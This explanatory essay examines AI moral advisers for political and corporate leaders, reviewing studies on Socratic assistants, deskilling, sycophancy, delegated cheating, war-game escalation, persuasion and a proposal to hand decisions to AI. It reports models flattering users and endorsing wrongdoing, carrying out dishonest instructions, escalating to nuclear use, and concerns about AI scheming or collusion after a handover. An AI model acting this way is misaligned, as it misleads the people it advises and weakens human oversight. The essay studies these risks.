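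The filters would also let through a sincere leader with mistaken values. Giubilini and Savulescu think the adviser could still help him, because its answers would sometimes surprise him. If it tells a man who believes in maximising happiness to give away most of his income, he has to change either his behaviour or his principle. Philosophers call the result of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". But a busy leader might dismiss the surprising answers and accept the convenient ones.

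### An adviser that only asks questions

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) argue that this adviser leaves its user too passive. She needn't understand how it got from her values to its verdict, so if it stopped working, she might decide no better than before she used it. And once she has entered her values, little would prompt the machine to challenge them.

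They propose an assistant that behaves more like Socrates. The user always gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant:

- checks her factual claims against data;
- points out words that she is using vaguely, and gaps or contradictions in her argument;
- tells her what the main ethical theories imply, and when her view departs a long way from common sense;
- warns her if she is tired, hungry or otherwise in a bad state to decide;
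- helps her carry out the decision once she has made it.

If a chief executive said a new model was "safe enough", the assistant might ask what she was comparing it with and who would bear the remaining risk.

Lara and Deckers describe an older teaching program about Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who asked his doctors to stop treating him. The program asked students whether the doctors should agree, showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and then asked again. A language model could now do the same for almost any decision. It could play a customer whom an AI agent had harmed, or an engineer who opposed a launch, and a chief executive could practise with it at any hour without revealing her doubts to colleagues. In a later paper, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara argues that AI can improve on human teachers only if it strengthens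 a person's ability to decide for herself.

Lara and Deckers want the assistant to have no ethical outlook of its own, but its questions could steer leaders much as Manne's economics course steered judges. It will push leaders to act sooner if it always asks about the downsides of delay, and to be more cautious if it always asks who might get hurt. Their version already has consistency built in as a value, and ethicists help configure it.

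The leaders who most need a questioning adviser may also be the least likely to use one. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong argues that reckless people value AI built for wisdom less and would be less likely to know what to do with it. He welcomes this because such AI would then mostly help responsible people. It also makes the technology less promising as a way to reform reckless leaders, although Leong thinks that using it might make some of them realise their foolishness.

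### Dependence and loss of skill

People who let a machine make their moral decisions may get worse at making them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. Lara and Deckers give this as one of five reasons not to let machines decide. The other four are that nobody agrees on which ethical theory to program, that the system may contain errors, that a computer lacks the emotional sensitivity that moral judgement requires, and that fixed rules would stop moral progress. The last two look weaker now than they did in 2019. They assumed that programmers must specify in advance what a machine treats as morally relevant, but language models learn this from a vast amount of human writing and can respond to cases nobody foresaw, though this doesn't show that they feel anything.

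One reply to the worry about deskilling is that leaders already depend on lawyers and economists, and that the public cares more about whether a president decides well than about personal growth. This is fair as long as the AI adviser works. But a leader also needs to notice when the adviser is wrong, and may have to decide without it in an emergency or after an enemy has tampered with it.

Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling in leaders, but there is evidence about other skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before they started using AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they later did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the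 fall.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more problems during practice than students without AI, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam where no one had AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as the students without AI.

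These results partly support Lara and Deckers, since an AI that made students do the thinking avoided most of the harm. But it left them no better at mathematics than ordinary practice did, so a Socratic assistant might likewise improve a leader's decisions only while she uses it.

### Why a good rating is not proof of good advice

People already think highly of AI's moral advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, took 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They asked 900 Americans to rate Appiah's advice and advice from GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

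The study measured what readers liked, hence the word "perceived" in its title. Readers may prefer clear, warm and complete advice even if it is wrong, and Appiah writes partly to entertain. The dilemmas were also private ones about families and friends, where a mistake seldom affects thousands of strangers.

An adviser should at least give the same answer to the same question, but an early version of ChatGPT did not. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They showed one answer or the other to 767 Americans, whose judgements moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Most said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.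 Newer models are probably more consistent, but they can still repeat the same bad advice, and users may be just as unaware of its influence.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It is a particular danger for leaders, who often have too many people agreeing with them already. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

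A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives more detail. The researchers tested the models, which included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, between March and August 2025. One set of questions came from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, the models gave the opposite answer 51% of the time on average.

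The researchers also asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half of them got a version instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. That half rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other half did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

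That last result casts doubt on any study that relies on users' ratings, including the comparison with Appiah. If people rate flattery more highly, a company that trains its model to earn high ratings will tend to produce a model that flatters them.

However, the other version had instructions to treat people's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared flattery with criticism, and some of the difference may come from the critical version making people more contrite. It doesn't show how much worse a flattering adviser is than a balanced one, or than no adviser. The researchers also measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they later apologised.

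The flattering version was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view, which suggests how flattery may work. A chief executive who describes a dispute with her safety team to an AI gives it only her side, and the AI may never raise the team's. She may not notice, because people called the flattering version "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. According to The Decoder, giving the AI a neutral, machine-like tone or reminding people that an AI had written the reply made no difference.

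Companies can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of the prompts in its own test, down from 14.5% for the model before it. But GPT-5 was among the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, so a good result on a company's own test does not prove that a model isn't sycophantic. Most of the 11 now have successors, and no independent team seems to have published the same test on the newer models.

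### When the adviser also acts

A leader who likes an AI adviser's plan can often tell the same system to carry it out. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people to test whether delegating to AI makes cheating easier. In most of the studies, people earned more money for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, and between 12% and 16% when they only set a dial between "accuracy" and "profit".

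The dial let people profit from a lie without telling it or ordering it. A chief executive who tells an AI agent to get a model through its safety review by Friday is in a similar position, because she could benefit if the agent hides problems, even though she hasn't asked it to. The experiments involved small stakes and people who were not leaders, but honesty dropped so much that even a much weaker effect among leaders would matter.

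The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human helpers or for language models, including the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a warning about honesty reduced the cheating, especially when it named the exact act that was forbidden, but usually did not eliminate it.

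### Language models in war games

Bad advice to a head of government could do the most harm in a military crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

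These models were playing leaders, not advising them, and they may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Listing nuclear strikes among the available moves may also have made them seem like normal options. The result is still worrying because real crises have deadlines too. An adviser that seemed moderate in months of routine use might behave differently in a crisis, when its advice matters most.

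In an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several older models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed in how much force they chose. The models' choices also depended on whether they decided at once or first simulated a discussion between advisers. Whoever sets up the system could therefore influence its advice about war without changing the model itself.

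No published study appears to have tested AI advice, moral or military, on people who hold high office. Lamparth's experts had relevant experience, but no AI advised them. The nearest evidence on business leaders concerns forecasts. In a study reported in *Harvard Business Review* (2025), Parra-Moyano and colleagues asked more than 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to one another. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse. The study covered only one share in one month, and optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if the price had risen sharply. The rise in confidence is more informative because it did not depend on the later share price.

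### Who configures the adviser

An AI adviser that can improve a leader's views can also steer them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A president's staff and visitors try to persuade him every day, but few are as persuasive as a champion debater, and none has unlimited time.

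An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), shows how much a model's persuasiveness depends on the people who set it up. Across three experiments with almost 77,000 people and 19 models, extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models packed their answers with information, so a leader who judges an adviser by how well-informed it sounds may trust a less accurate one.

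The company that makes an AI adviser chooses its training, and whoever installs it in a leader's office usually writes its hidden instructions. A chief of staff who wanted a war, or a supplier who wanted a contract, could change a few lines of those instructions and affect hundreds of conversations. A leader could protect herself by asking two companies' models the same question and by having someone outside her office check the instructions. The head of an AI company has a further problem, because his own staff probably trained his adviser.

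### Three advisers and a failed test

Suppose a chief executive wants to release a new model next week. The company allows a model to exceed its instructions in at most 1% of test runs, and this one did so in 3%. She thinks the test was unrealistic and asks an AI adviser whether she can go ahead.

A flattering adviser agrees that the test was unrealistic and praises her for looking beyond a single number. Its approval tells her almost nothing. Suppose she starts out 70% sure that the model is safe, and the adviser approves 95% of the safe models she asks about and 90% of the unsafe ones. After it approves, the chance that the model is safe is

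0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 71%

If she mistakes it for a candid adviser, which would approve 80% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, she will put the chance at about 86%. The flattery harms her by making her 15 points too confident.

Suppose a leader wants to release a model that failed a test she calls unrealistic. A questioning AI adviser asks whether she thought so before the model failed, who designed the test, whether they agree with her, and how long a better one would take. If she can't answer, she can ask the test's designers. This adviser would probably help a conscientious leader most, because it shows her that she objected to the test only after the bad result. But she can end the conversation whenever she likes, and a leader who has already decided to release the model may use the questions to rehearse her defence.

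A verdict-giving adviser says that she should delay for a month, and shows its working. It estimates a 2% chance that the model will cause $5 billion of harm to other people, and expects another month of work to remove 80% of that risk. The benefit of waiting is therefore

0.02 × $5 billion × 0.8 = $80 million

and waiting would cost the company $60 million. The verdict is clear and quick, but fragile. If the chance of harm is 1%, the benefit falls to $40 million and the verdict changes. It also changes if she counts harm to strangers half as heavily as her company's losses. An adviser of the kind that Giubilini and Savulescu describe would accept her weighting, unless its filters ruled it out, and tell her to release.

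All these figures are invented, but they suggest an order for using the advisers. She could write down her own decision and reasons, answer the questions, and only then read a verdict, with its assumptions stated so that her safety team can dispute them. She has a week before the release, and this would take an afternoon. None of the three advisers would detect a problem that her staff had kept from her unless it could read the test results itself.

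### Handing decisions to morally reflective AI

If AI advice became much better than human judgement, a leader who overruled it would usually be making a mistake. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, concludes in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. He wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research organisation.

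He argues that developers can design AI to be virtuous, whereas evolution had no such aim for humans, and that AI will be more intelligent than people and fast enough to keep up with a world that other AI systems are changing. Nearly every past society committed moral atrocities that it thought normal, so ours probably does too, and AI that merely copied our values would make our errors permanent. He wants the systems in charge to reason about ethics and revise their conclusions. He thinks advice alone would not be enough, because people tend to ignore moral conclusions they dislike.

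He does not want to hand over power to AI systems until there is strong evidence that they are not scheming against people. He also wants them first to be good at philosophy, stable in their preferences, willing to revise their values, far more intelligent than people, and proven on smaller decisions such as running a company.

Many people will object that nobody elected the AI. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that democracy may be valuable mainly because it tends to produce good decisions. But voters can dismiss their representatives. He would like an early handover to AI to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. Once AI controlled the courts and the security forces, though, that process would work only if the AI complied. He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system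 and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe.

Verifying that an AI is wise is the harder problem. Adelstein compares a human veto over a wise AI to a beginner's veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. We know that Carlsen is better because he wins, but ethics has no comparable test. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI does philosophy better than the best humans. This could work to some extent, since people can often recognise a good argument they could not have invented. But philosophers still disagree about the questions he considers most important, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. If an AI reached a shocking conclusion about one of them, the philosophers could not tell whether it was right. A reader commenting at Forethought doubted that there are any moral truths to discover.

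Another reader worried that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait until it was in charge, and then rewrite its values, which nobody can do to a person. Adelstein would require AI systems from several rival companies to agree on a plan before it went ahead, with outside investigators checking for collusion. The reader replied that a conspirator would then have only a few people to win over. Those people would be the heads of AI companies and the officials who regulate them, so the safety of the handover would depend on their character when they had the most to gain from cheating.
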